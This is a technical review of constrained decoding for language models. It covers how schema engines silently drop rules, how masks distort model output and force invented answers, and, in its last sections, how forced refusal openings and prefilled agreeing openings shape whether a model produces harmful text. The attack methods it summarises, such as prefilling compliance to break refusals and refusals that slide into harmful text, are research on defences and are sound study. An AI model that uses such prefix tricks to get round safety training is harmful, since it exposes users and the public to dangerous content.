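Each count is the number of categories with at least one failure, so it doesn't measure how often an engine fails. The counts for Outlines and llama.cpp are low partly because these engines rejected some schemas, and an engine can't let bad output through on a schema it never processed. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark and so has an interest in its own good result, but the code is public and others can rerun it.

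### Rejecting a schema or enforcing part of it

Suppose a booking system needs a date in 2026. Its schema asks for a string in date format that also matches the pattern `^2026`, which means it starts with those digits. An engine that can't combine the two rules can return an error, so the developer knows to change the schema or the engine. It can also silently drop the pattern and enforce only the date format.

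This example comes from .txt, a company that sells a rival engine called dotjson. The company reports that many engines, including XGrammar, ignore the pattern and allow any date, and calls this "silent constraint violation". In *GRID*, Arjmandi (2026) makes the same distinction between errors reporting that a schema is unsupported and "silent correctness gaps".

Without the pattern, the date rule is no longer guaranteed by construction and depends on the model's behaviour. The model will probably still write dates in 2026, because the prompt mentions the year or all the test bookings fall in it, so the developer could test the system for months without a failure. But if a customer then asks for a room on 2 January, the model may write `2027-01-02`, and the mask will allow it. The missing rule is harder to notice because the mask still enforces the rest of the schema.

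Geng and colleagues give a sense of how often this may happen by comparing the features each schema uses with those each engine's documentation listed as supported. By that measure, XGrammar fully supported 33% of the hard schemas but accepted 69%, so at least half of the schemas it accepted used a feature not listed as supported. For Guidance, the figures were 54% and 60%. The measure is rough. It counts OpenAI as supporting none of the hard schemas, yet OpenAI accepted 9% of them and its output complied with every one it accepted.

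There is a reasonable case for accepting such schemas. Guidance produced valid output for 41% of all the hard schemas, XGrammar for 28% and OpenAI for 9%. A developer who validates every output anyway may prefer an engine that enforces most of a schema to one that rejects it. Geng and colleagues accept loose enforcement as a legitimate strategy if the engine's makers implement it carefully and are open about it. Loose enforcement becomes a problem when a developer assumes that an accepted schema is fully enforced and skips validation.

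Users can also miss an engine's open rejection of a schema. According to llama.cpp's documentation for llguidance, the engine inside Guidance, unsupported schemas produce an error message and "no keywords are silently ignored". But according to the same documentation, the program currently prints errors to its error log "and generation continues". If that includes schema errors, a developer who doesn't read the log could receive output generated without a mask and not know it.

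### What later versions have fixed

XGrammar matters most here because, according to .txt, most programs that serve models use it by default. Geng and colleagues tested version 0.1.6, from December 2024, and their checklist showed no support for limits on string length, list length or the number of fields, or for formats such as dates. By January 2026, version 0.1.29 had passed all the tests for those constraints in .txt's *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026).

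In the same comparison, XGrammar passed on 27 of 59 keywords and basic behaviours, openly rejected one, and still failed at least one test on 31. For 25 of those 31, it let invalid text through. For example, it allowed 11 when the schema required a multiple of 5, and `[1, 1]` when the schema required a list without repeats. For the other six, its only error was blocking valid text. One schema, for example, described a list with a string and then an integer but didn't require both. XGrammar blocked `["id"]`, so a model with no integer to report would have had to make one up.

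The comparison helps .txt sell dotjson, which failed on only one of the 59, but the page prints the schema and the input for every failure, so readers can check them. Dotjson's one failure involved the keyword `oneOf`, which requires a text to fit exactly one of several options. By default, dotjson accepts a text that fits at least one. The company says users often want this and offers a setting to turn it off.

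Cao and colleagues ran a more recent check from outside that rivalry. They gave XGrammar 0.2.8, in its strict mode, 305 schemas that their own software had rejected because of `oneOf` or `allOf`. XGrammar accepted 298. For 124 of these, a limited search found a complete JSON text that the grammar allowed and the schema forbade. Version 0.1.27 also allowed 123 of the 124 texts, so these are mostly old errors. The search only looked for errors in the newer version, so it can't show how many the developers had fixed between the two.

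Some of these errors matter more than others. One schema used `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one option, and listed both "integer" and "number". XGrammar allowed 0, which is invalid because it matches both, but whoever wrote the schema probably didn't mean to forbid every whole number. Another schema required an object, meaning a record with named fields. XGrammar allowed 0 there too, and a program expecting a record would probably crash. The 305 schemas were chosen for being difficult, so the result can't be used to estimate how often XGrammar fails on ordinary ones.

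Other developers have worked around the gaps. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, added a guard that checks each schema before XGrammar receives it. In version 0.9.0, the guard returned an error for `multipleOf`, `uniqueItems`, `patternProperties` and several other keywords, instead of letting XGrammar silently fail to enforce them. But it didn't check for `not`, `if` or `allOf`, all of which XGrammar 0.1.29 later failed in .txt's tests. It also checked for `uniqueItems` only where the schema gave the type as exactly "array", so it missed fields that could be an array or null. vLLM's current documentation lists the guard together with a new function for reading lists of types, which should fix the second problem.

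Outlines has changed so much that its old scores are a poor guide to how it performs now. Arjmandi reports that the 1.x versions have no engine of their own for context-free grammars and use another, llguidance by default. That remark doesn't cover JSON schemas, so we can't tell from it whether the time-outs are gone.

### Failures outside the translation

An engine can also go wrong with a perfect grammar. Arjmandi's own engine, GRID, writes database queries and comes with proofs that rest on explicit assumptions, including that every column name in the database fits the engine's pattern for names. Within 100 queries, the engine encountered a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`. The pattern didn't allow brackets, so the mask became empty. Random testing later showed that the engine could reuse a stored mask from one database for another with different names. The proofs were correct,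 but the program hadn't met their assumptions. Arjmandi fixed both problems.

Users of commercial and open services report failures too. In *Guaranteed structured output is not working (bug report)*, a customer of Groq, a company that hosts models, describes about 10% of requests ending in a validation error, although Groq promised constrained decoding in its documentation. An exact mask applied until the output is complete can't produce such an error, so either something cut the outputs short or the mask and the validator disagreed, though the service did catch the bad output. In *tool_choice*, paolovic reports that requiring the model GLM-5.2 to call a tool made vLLM 0.24.0, running XGrammar, return an error or hang. This fault doesn't break the promise that finished output is valid, since there was no output.

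### Checking an engine before relying on it

The simplest protection is to validate every output with a separate program before using it. If the software releases only outputs that pass, the validator provides the guarantee by construction that the grammar was meant to provide. The validator must also be configured correctly. For instance, the common Python library `jsonschema` doesn't check formats such as dates unless the developer enables this check.

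Validation can work well without a mask. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested 9,558 real schemas and found that checking each output and feeding the errors back to the model reached 95% coverage, while popular mask engines reached as little as 50%. The checks and retries typically added one to three seconds per schema. A developer can also use both methods, with a mask to prevent most errors and a validator to catch the rest.

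An engine may accept a schema without enforcing every rule in it, and developers can check for this without running a model. For each rule, the developer writes a text that breaks only that rule and feeds it to the engine token by token, as Geng and colleagues did. For the booking system, one such text would be a date in 2027. If the engine allows it, the rule isn't being enforced. The test is quick enough to repeat after every upgrade. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends running automated tests with randomly varied schemas and tracking how often the first attempt is valid. Developers can also copy the Groq customer's test, a prompt written to mislead the model into using a different format. Such a prompt can't break the format if the mask works, so any invalid output that wasn't cut short points to a fault in the software.

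Simple schemas are much easier to test thoroughly. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explicitly assumes that XGrammar interprets its grammars according to the paper's formal definitions. The parts of the grammar that are filled in for each request use only quoted text and lists of alternatives, so 16 tests could cover both constructs, along with the names most likely to cause trouble. All 16 passed. A developer who can replace `allOf` and `oneOf` with a plain list of fields gets a similar advantage, because the engine has fewer rules to mistranslate.

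## Does an output that fits the schema contain the right content?

A mask controls the form of an output, so even a perfect decoding engine leaves the values in the fields to the model. If a schema asks for the length of a meeting in whole minutes, the mask guarantees a whole number, but it allows both 30 and 180, whatever the user asked for.

Without a mask, an output can be correct and valid, wrong but valid, or invalid. An exact mask removes the last possibility for finished outputs, so

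P(correct) = 1 − P(valid but wrong)

An output that would have been invalid without the schema constraint becomes either a correct record or a wrong one that still fits the schema. Only testing can show how often each happens.

### Errors that a mask repairs

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling functions. Each model did every task under three conditions (without a mask, with Outlines, and with XGrammar), always taking the most probable token. For extraction tasks, content accuracy is the share of field values that match the expected ones, from 0 to 1. For function calls, it measures on the same scale whether the right functions and the required parameters are present.

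| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, either mask | Content, no mask | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

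The masks made every output valid and improved the content of the outputs from every model that had written invalid ones. Without the mask on the receipt task, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini extracted the correct values, and their only mistake was to write prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or with a dollar sign. The mask allowed only numbers for prices, and both models' scores on the task went from 0 to 1.

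Another task needed two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without a mask, and scored 0.2. The schema required a list of at least one call, so the single call was valid. This seems to be the only task on which the model lost points with XGrammar, since 13 perfect scores and one of 0.2 average 0.943. A stricter schema could have required both calls, but only if the developer knew in advance that the request needed both.

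With XGrammar, Llama 3.2 1B made both calls, included every parameter and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan checked that the email had a body but not what the body said, so even the content scores in the table are somewhat too high.

The test is too small to rank the models. Each model produced only one output per task and condition, so a single invalid output lowers a model's validity score by seven points.

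A larger test of function calls found the same pattern. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared calls with and without an enforced schema and measured accuracy as how often a model chose the expected function and arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote only valid calls even without the schema, and enforcing it left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. For Qwen3 8B, the schema raised validity by 15.5 points, from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy by only 5.5 points, from 52.0% to 57.5%.

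### Valid records with wrong values

Masks can also lower accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 problems each, including two-step arithmetic, Boolean logic and keeping track of who holds an object. The prompt asked for JSON in one condition, and a mask enforced a schema with only an answer field in another. The mask raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

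That comparison counts the unmasked models' right answers even when they are inside broken JSON, which a program might not be able to read. If only right answers in usable form count, the average scores are nearly equal, at 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. Individual models differed widely. Ray's figures imply that, with the mask, the two Qwen models lost about 6 and 13 points on this measure and SmolLM2 gained about 16. SmolLM2 had the most to gain because it wrote valid JSON less than half the time without the mask.

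All three models produced more records that were valid but wrong, and the share of such records rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A developer's validator catches broken JSON but passes these records.

Ray's second test used 200 calendar requests and one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Every output was valid with and without the mask, but the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The masked output had the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

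The calendar errors don't fit well with Ray's suggestion that small models have little capacity to spare for formatting while they solve a problem. A general shortage of capacity would probably have caused errors in several fields, but all 104 wrong bookings had a wrong duration, and bookings with only the topic wrong fell from seven to none.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, on filling in schemas of 12 to 369 fields from 35 PDF documents. When the researchers put the schema in the prompt, 90% of the outputs for sports results were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Part of that gap comes from strict scoring, because a long list of athletes could fail as a whole over differences in structure even when most of its values were right.

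In a repeat of the test with the vendors' structured-output modes, which use masks, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. The proof that masked output is valid still holds, because it covers only finished outputs under a schema that the engine has accepted. All three vendors rejected the résumé schema, although prompting alone had produced valid output for it in 26 of 42 attempts.

On the other four schemas, the models together got about 600 fields right in each mode. (This figure is the sum of the per-model results, which don't match some of the paper's printed totals.) Some models' scores rose or fell sharply between modes. GPT-5's score fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from 0% to 32.3% on research papers. GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

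A separate parser keeps track of the grammar, so a mask can affect the model only through the tokens it allows. This counts against Ferguson and colleagues' suggestion that tracking the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document. Each model processed each document only once per mode, so chance may explain part of the change.

### Why tests disagree about the cost

Verma also measured accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems, with five runs per model. The models answered first in free text, then with a prompt that requested JSON, and then with both that prompt and a mask. Adding the mask to the JSON request lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

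Geng and colleagues, whose benchmark also compared engines on real schemas, found small gains in accuracy. They tested four engines with Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.7 points on problems from the same mathematics collection and by 0 to 3.3 points on two other reasoning tasks.

| Source | Model and task | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen3 8B, school mathematics | 95.1% | 93.9% |
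| Verma | gpt-oss-20b, school mathematics | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Verma | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |
| Ray | Qwen2.5 1.5B, calendar bookings | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | GPT-5, credit agreements | 86.9% | 70.0% |

The two results for Llama 3.1 8B are the most puzzling. Both tests used the same type of problem, and the model's accuracy without a mask was the same, but with a mask it was 55% in one test and up to 84% in the other. The difference must come from something else, such as the schema, the prompt or the engine.

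The choice of schema may have the largest effect on whether the answer is right. Geng and colleagues used a schema with a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field. A model writes from left to right, so it can use its working only if the working comes before the answer. Ray found some support for this in a smaller test of four models. With a schema that had only an answer field, 26.8% of answers were right. This rose to 36.5% with an added field for a rationale, and to 40.7% when the model solved the problem freely before formatting the answer. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell to 10% when it had to answer through a function call, because it wrote the arguments and no reasoning. A plain JSON mode, which left more room for reasoning, lowered accuracy by about 9 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

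The model matters too, since Qwen3 8B lost only 1.2 points in the test where Llama lost 25.3. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that most recent closed models lose little or nothing when they have to use a format. The open models in its tests lost much more.

Lee and colleagues disagree with Verma about the cause. They found that most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt, before any mask was applied. In Verma's test, the request alone lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points and raised it for two of the three models. Both results could be right, because Verma tested three models on one kind of problem, whereas Lee and colleagues tested ten on mathematics, science, logic and writing.

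Test settings can also make a model look less accurate than it is. In Verma's first run, Qwen3 8B scored 27% in free text, far below its usual score of about 92%. The model's thinking mode had been left on, and the length limit cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer.

Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the format afterwards, as do Lee and colleagues, who report that this recovers most of the lost accuracy. If a model does the reformatting, it can still copy a value wrongly. Ordinary code avoids that risk when the first output is regular enough to parse. In Ray's calendar test, code repackaged the unmasked bookings and accuracy stayed at 91.5%.

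### How a mask can change the answer

Blocking a token changes the text that the model continues from. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, the right answer is 89000 and the model is about to write "89,000". The mask blocks the comma, and the model may instead write "890000", which is a valid number but ten times too large.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem using words. A model gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", which the grammar forbids. Of the remaining words, "real" is slightly more probable than the others, and the model writes "real disaster". The grammar also allows the correct answer, "major success", but the model can no longer produce it after writing "real".

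In both cases, the mask checks only whether some valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must have 0 for every later digit, while one that starts with 1 can have any other four digits, so there are 1 + 16 = 17 valid strings.

Suppose the model has no preference, so each digit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Each of the 32 possible strings then has probability 1/32. If we keep only the valid strings and rescale, each has probability

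(1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17

A mask gives a different result. Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 has probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings has probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. The output is always valid, but 00000 appears more than eight times as often as it would if the mask preserved the model's relative probabilities for valid strings.

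The missing quantity is the chance that the model, left unmasked after a given token, would go on to finish a valid string. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call this future validity and write it as Φ. If p(y) is the model's probability for token y, the probability that keeps its preferences is

p(y) × Φ(y) / (sum of p(w) × Φ(w) over all allowed tokens w)

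In the example, an unmasked model that has written 0 needs four more zeros to produce a valid output, so Φ(0) = 1/16. After a 1, any continuation is valid, so Φ(1) = 1. The formula gives 0 a weight of 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1 a weight of 1/2 × 1 = 16/32. Rescaling these weights gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. An ordinary mask leaves Φ out, so its probabilities are correct only when Φ is the same for every allowed token.

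Nie and colleagues measured the distortion with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 to 1. In the binary example it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44. For Qwen3 8B and small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it was between 0.17 and 0.68.

If a model would write a valid output with probability v without a mask, the distance between the masked distribution and the ideal one is at most 1 − v, provided that the masked output always finishes. The ideal distribution keeps only the valid strings and rescales their probabilities. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid string, because it only scales up the allowed tokens, and rescaling doesn't lower it either. The two distributions therefore share at least v of their total probability. If a model follows the format 95% of the time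 on its own, the mask can shift the probability of any answer by at most 5 percentage points from the ideal. This is a good reason to describe the format in the prompt even when a mask enforces it.

The limit also casts doubt on Ray's calendar result. All the unmasked bookings were valid, so an exact mask with the same prompt and settings should have blocked and changed almost nothing. Where every one of Verma's function calls was already valid, the mask didn't change accuracy. A fall of 43.5 points suggests some other difference. For example, the engine may have allowed only one order of fields or one style of spacing, or the parser may have accepted text around the JSON that the mask blocked. The result is still a warning about that setup, but it is weak evidence about masks in general.

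### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to sample whole outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This preserves exactly the relative probabilities that the model assigns to valid outputs, but it can take many attempts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to generate test scripts for a database program, and only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar. At that rate, one valid script takes about 250 attempts.

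An earlier method, ASAp, records the dead ends it encounters and uses them to improve its estimates of Φ. It eventually reaches the right distribution, but this can take thousands of samples. In the database task, its first 100 samples were further from the target than samples drawn with an ordinary mask.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked output and revise it repeatedly:

1. Pick a random point in the current output w and keep the text before it.
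2. Let the model write a new ending under the mask, which gives a candidate w′.
3. Replace w with w′ with probability min(1, P(w′) q(w | w′) / (P(w) q(w′ | w))), and otherwise keep w.
4. Repeat a chosen number of times.

Here P is the model's probability without the mask, and q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ when the current output is w. The rule lowers the chance of accepting outputs that the mask proposes too often.

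In the binary-string example, the simplest version proposes a whole new string each round. All 17 valid strings have the same P, so the target probability for each is 1/17, or 0.059. But the mask proposes 00000 with probability 1/2 and each other string with probability 1/32. A move away from 00000 is always accepted, while a move to it is accepted with probability (1/32) / (1/2) = 1/16. The probability of 00000 starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.27 after one round, 0.16 after two, and 0.069 after five.

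Every output from this method is valid, and the distribution of outputs provably approaches the target as the number of rounds grows. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds gives an approximation, and each round requires more generation.

Özgü and colleagues avoid the repeated generation by training a small separate model to estimate Φ. For each grammar, they label 1,000 unmasked outputs as valid or invalid and train the model on the parser's state and the next token. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the estimate to each allowed token's score. One version came closer to the target distribution than an ordinary mask on 12 of 14 small grammars and three of four database queries, and ran at roughly the same speed. The mask still guarantees validity, but the improvement in the distribution was only observed in tests and may not carry over to other grammars.

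Nie and colleagues computed Φ exactly for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, which removed the distortion. For context-free grammars in general, they prove that computing Φ is at least as hard as counting all the valid strings of a given length, a problem believed to have no fast general solution. They also prove a conditional guarantee for estimates. If every estimate of Φ is within δ of the true value, the distance from the correct distribution for the next token is at most

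δ / (Φ̄ − δ)

where Φ̄ is the average of Φ over the allowed tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities. At the first binary digit, Φ̄ is 17/32, so an error of 0.05 limits the distance to about 0.10. For one of their JSON formats Φ̄ was 0.066, and the same error gives a limit of about 3. That says nothing, because the distance can never exceed 1.

Even a perfect correction guarantees only that outputs follow the model's own probabilities among valid answers. If a wrong answer has 90% of that probability, a perfect sampler returns it 90% of the time. In the binary example, if 00000 were the right answer, the uncorrected mask would return it half the time and the corrected sampler only once in 17. Tuccio and colleagues also point out that the probability a model gives to a text is an imperfect measure of its quality. When they trained models to favour likely outputs, the models tended to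 produce generic text that left out information from the input.

### When the schema has no place for "unknown"

Suppose a program uses a model to classify a product's customer reviews as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", but the product has no reviews. Without a mask, the model assigns 98% probability to a reply that there are no reviews, 1.2% to "neutral", 0.6% to "positive" and 0.2% to "negative". The mask rules out the first reply and rescales the other probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%. The program receives one of the three labels, and nothing in the record shows that the model would almost certainly have replied that there were no reviews.

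When every output that fits the schema is false, the mask guarantees a made-up answer even from the best possible model. Neither improving the model nor correcting the distortion the mask introduces can fix this.

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on inputs that contained no evidence for the fields they had to fill in. The models answered in prose, in a schema with a "no evidence" value, or in a schema with required fields and no such value. Under the third format, all nine open models and GPT-5.5 invented an answer every time, and an instruction meant to prevent this had no effect on four of six models. A developer who has reduced invented answers with a careful prompt can therefore lose the benefit by switching to structured output.

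A model that doesn't know a value can still write "unknown" in a free-text field, but in a number field it may write 0, which the receiving program could take for a real measurement. Ferguson and colleagues note that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a field or leave it empty when it has difficulty, whereas a mask forces it to include every required field.

Function calls can also fit the schema and still be wrong. Chavan's schema, which required at least one call, let a model make one call when two were needed. It would also have forced a call when none was appropriate. Similarly, a schema that requires a list of instructions prevents the model from refusing, unless the service handles refusals separately or the model puts the refusal in a text field.

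A tighter format can make content worse. Removing "unknown" from the list of allowed values gives the receiving program a stronger guarantee and fewer cases to handle, but it also removes the only correct answer for some inputs. Developers can avoid this by allowing an empty value, an empty list of calls or a field for declining, and by writing the receiving program to handle them.

The mask then guarantees that the model can decline, but whether it does so at the right times depends on the model's behaviour. Verma tested this with requests that none of the available functions could handle. Qwen3 8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 79.0% and Mistral 7B in only 46.0%. Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was needed, so a test with only such requests would have missed the difference between them.

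Developers can also record how much probability the mask removes at each step. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) uses this quantity in its study of when models decline to call a tool. In the review example, the mask would remove 98% of the probability at the step where the model chose a label, which is a good reason to have a person check the record. But a high figure doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. The mask also removes most of the probability when a model was about to open with "Here is the JSON", and that model may still write the right answer.

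## What does a model write after a forced refusal?

In a forced refusal, as with a schema, the software fixes part of the output and the model writes the rest. The software can guarantee that the output opens with "I cannot help with that.", but only tests can show what a given model tends to write next.

### Why forcing a refusal looked promising

A chatbot usually starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that this safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a problem they called shallow safety alignment (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024).

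They compared the base and safety-trained versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On harmful requests, the trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then took harmful answers that another model had written and measured, token by token, how far the two versions disagreed about what should come next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

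D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p is the trained model's probability and q the base model's. D is zero when the two agree. If only two tokens were possible and the trained model gave them 0.9 and 0.1 where the base model gave 0.1 and 0.9, D would be 1.76. With 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.45 and 0.55, it would be 0.005. In the experiment, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have done.

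Qi and colleagues blame the training methods. People who write example replies for training don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is nothing to penalise later in the reply. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found the same result in a newer model, Llama 3. Across six kinds of attack, the 8-billion-parameter version refused 480 times, and 478 of those refusals began within the first five tokens.

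If safety depends so heavily on the first few tokens, forcing a model to begin with a refusal might be enough to make its reply safe. Qi and colleagues tested this on the base models, which had no safety training, using 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the table gives the share that were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
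| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Every opening made harmful replies much less common, but even after the best one, about seven of Llama's 330 replies and three of Gemma's were harmful. The safety-trained versions wrote no harmful replies after any of these openings, but they had little room to improve, since their rates without a forced opening were 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma.

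The wording of the opening made a large difference. Adding "fulfill" to "I cannot" cut Llama's rate by two thirds, probably because "I cannot" can also begin a helpful sentence, such as "I cannot stress enough how important the right tools are." None of the five openings was a complete sentence, so the model usually had to finish a refusal before it could write anything else. "I cannot help with that." is a complete sentence, after which the model can start a new one on any subject, so the rates in the table may be too optimistic for that opening.

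### Why Prefix Guidance needed a classifier

A forced refusal also affects harmless requests. In *Prefix Guidance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked the model Vicuna for three topics related to fitness and forced its answer to open with a refusal. The model apologised and said that it couldn't name any because the list it had received was incomplete. It made up this reason to fit the forced opening.

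Zhao and colleagues used these reasons to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After a harmful request, the model tended to explain that the request was unethical or illegal, and after a harmless one it tended to invent a practical obstacle. Their defence, Prefix Guidance, works in four steps:

1. The software forces the opening, and the model writes 50 more tokens.
2. A separate classifier reads the draft and decides whether the stated reason is that the request is harmful.
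3. If it is, the model continues the draft to the end, and the user gets the refusal.
4. If it isn't, the software discards the draft and the model answers the request again with no forced opening.

The fourth step removes the guarantee about the opening. If the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the user gets an ordinary reply, which may open in any way. The forced opening serves mainly to test the request. For one of the three models, Llama 2, the opening that worked best was the word "I", which isn't a refusal.

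Zhao and colleagues tested the defence with 50 harmful requests and five kinds of attack. On Vicuna, the attacks' average success rate fell from 94.4% to 12.8%. Four of the attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, but the fifth succeeded 54% of the time. On a third model, Guanaco, the average fell from 89.6% to 16%. The defence lowered the quality of Vicuna's and Guanaco's answers to ordinary questions by 4% to 5%. These results combine the effects of the opening and the classifier, so they don't show how much the opening would achieve alone.

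Any reply that contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also counts as a refusal in these rates, and the forced opening on Guanaco contains that phrase. For one attack on Guanaco, the success rate was 12%, but an AI judge gave the 50 replies an average harm score of 3.18 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, for a total of 159. Even if the six successful attacks all scored 5, the 44 replies counted as refusals must have averaged (159 − 30) / 44, or about 2.9, which is far from harmless. Some of them probably continued from the forced opening into harmful text, but the averages aren't enough to tell how many.

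### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

The clearest measurements of harm after a refusal come from fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on new examples. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing programs, on harmful examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For each request, they recorded the probability that the model would open with a refusal, then checked what it wrote.

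| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refusals followed by harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

The model refused and then wrote harmful text for 83 of the 110 requests. A strong initial preference for refusing offered little protection, since more than two thirds of the replies in the highest band still became harmful.

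The model wrote these refusals itself, but the result is still relevant to forced refusals, because a model calculates the next token the same way whether it or the software supplied the preceding text. If software had forced exactly the openings this model wrote, the harmful continuations would have been just as likely. A different wording might have worked better, as it did for the base models.

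After a forced refusal, Qi's base models wrote harmful text at most 16% of the time, far less often than this fine-tuned model did. The most likely reason is the difference in training. A base model learns from ordinary text, in which people who refuse to help seldom go on to help. The fine-tuned model learned from examples of harmful answers, which could make harmful text more likely at every position, including after a refusal. The scoring may also explain part of the gap. In their main tests, Tian and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 5, and a score of 3 covers replies that engage with the request "without clearly severe harm". If they scored these 110 requests the same way, some of the 83 cases may be mild.

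A further experiment, by Tian and colleagues, tested whether protecting the start of a reply is enough. They fine-tuned five models on harmful data while also training them to keep refusing a few fixed harmful requests. One version of this defence trained only the first token of the refusal, and another trained the whole refusal. On average, the models complied with 95.1% of harmful programming requests without a defence, 61.7% with the first-token version, and 23.1% with the whole-refusal version. The two versions differed only in whether they trained the later tokens, so those tokens account for the 38.6-percentage-point difference.

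Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *No, of Course I Can!* that a model can still write harmful text after a defence has a safe model write the first tokens of the reply.

### How an opening influences the rest of the reply

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why openings matter so much and why they sometimes fail, based on the tendency of language models to continue in the direction a text has already taken. The researchers gave two base models 256 harmful requests, each with a ready-made refusal and a ready-made harmful answer, and measured the probability of each successive token. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed high, so the base models could already continue a refusal once it had started.

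Ordinary training on example replies pushes up the score of the correct next token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it already gives a later word a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05. Safety training of this kind therefore changes the scores of the tokens that start a refusal much more than those of later tokens.

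Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this argument by assuming that later tokens are almost certain. The probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, where the push is still 0.5. They acknowledge that the data support the assumption only loosely, so the proof probably explains only part of the pattern. They also found that a long refusal gives little protection once some harmful text follows it, because the model then tends to continue that text.

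Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked inside models while an opening influenced them. The experiments forced the models to begin by agreeing to help, the opposite of a forced refusal. Most of the models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the forced opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

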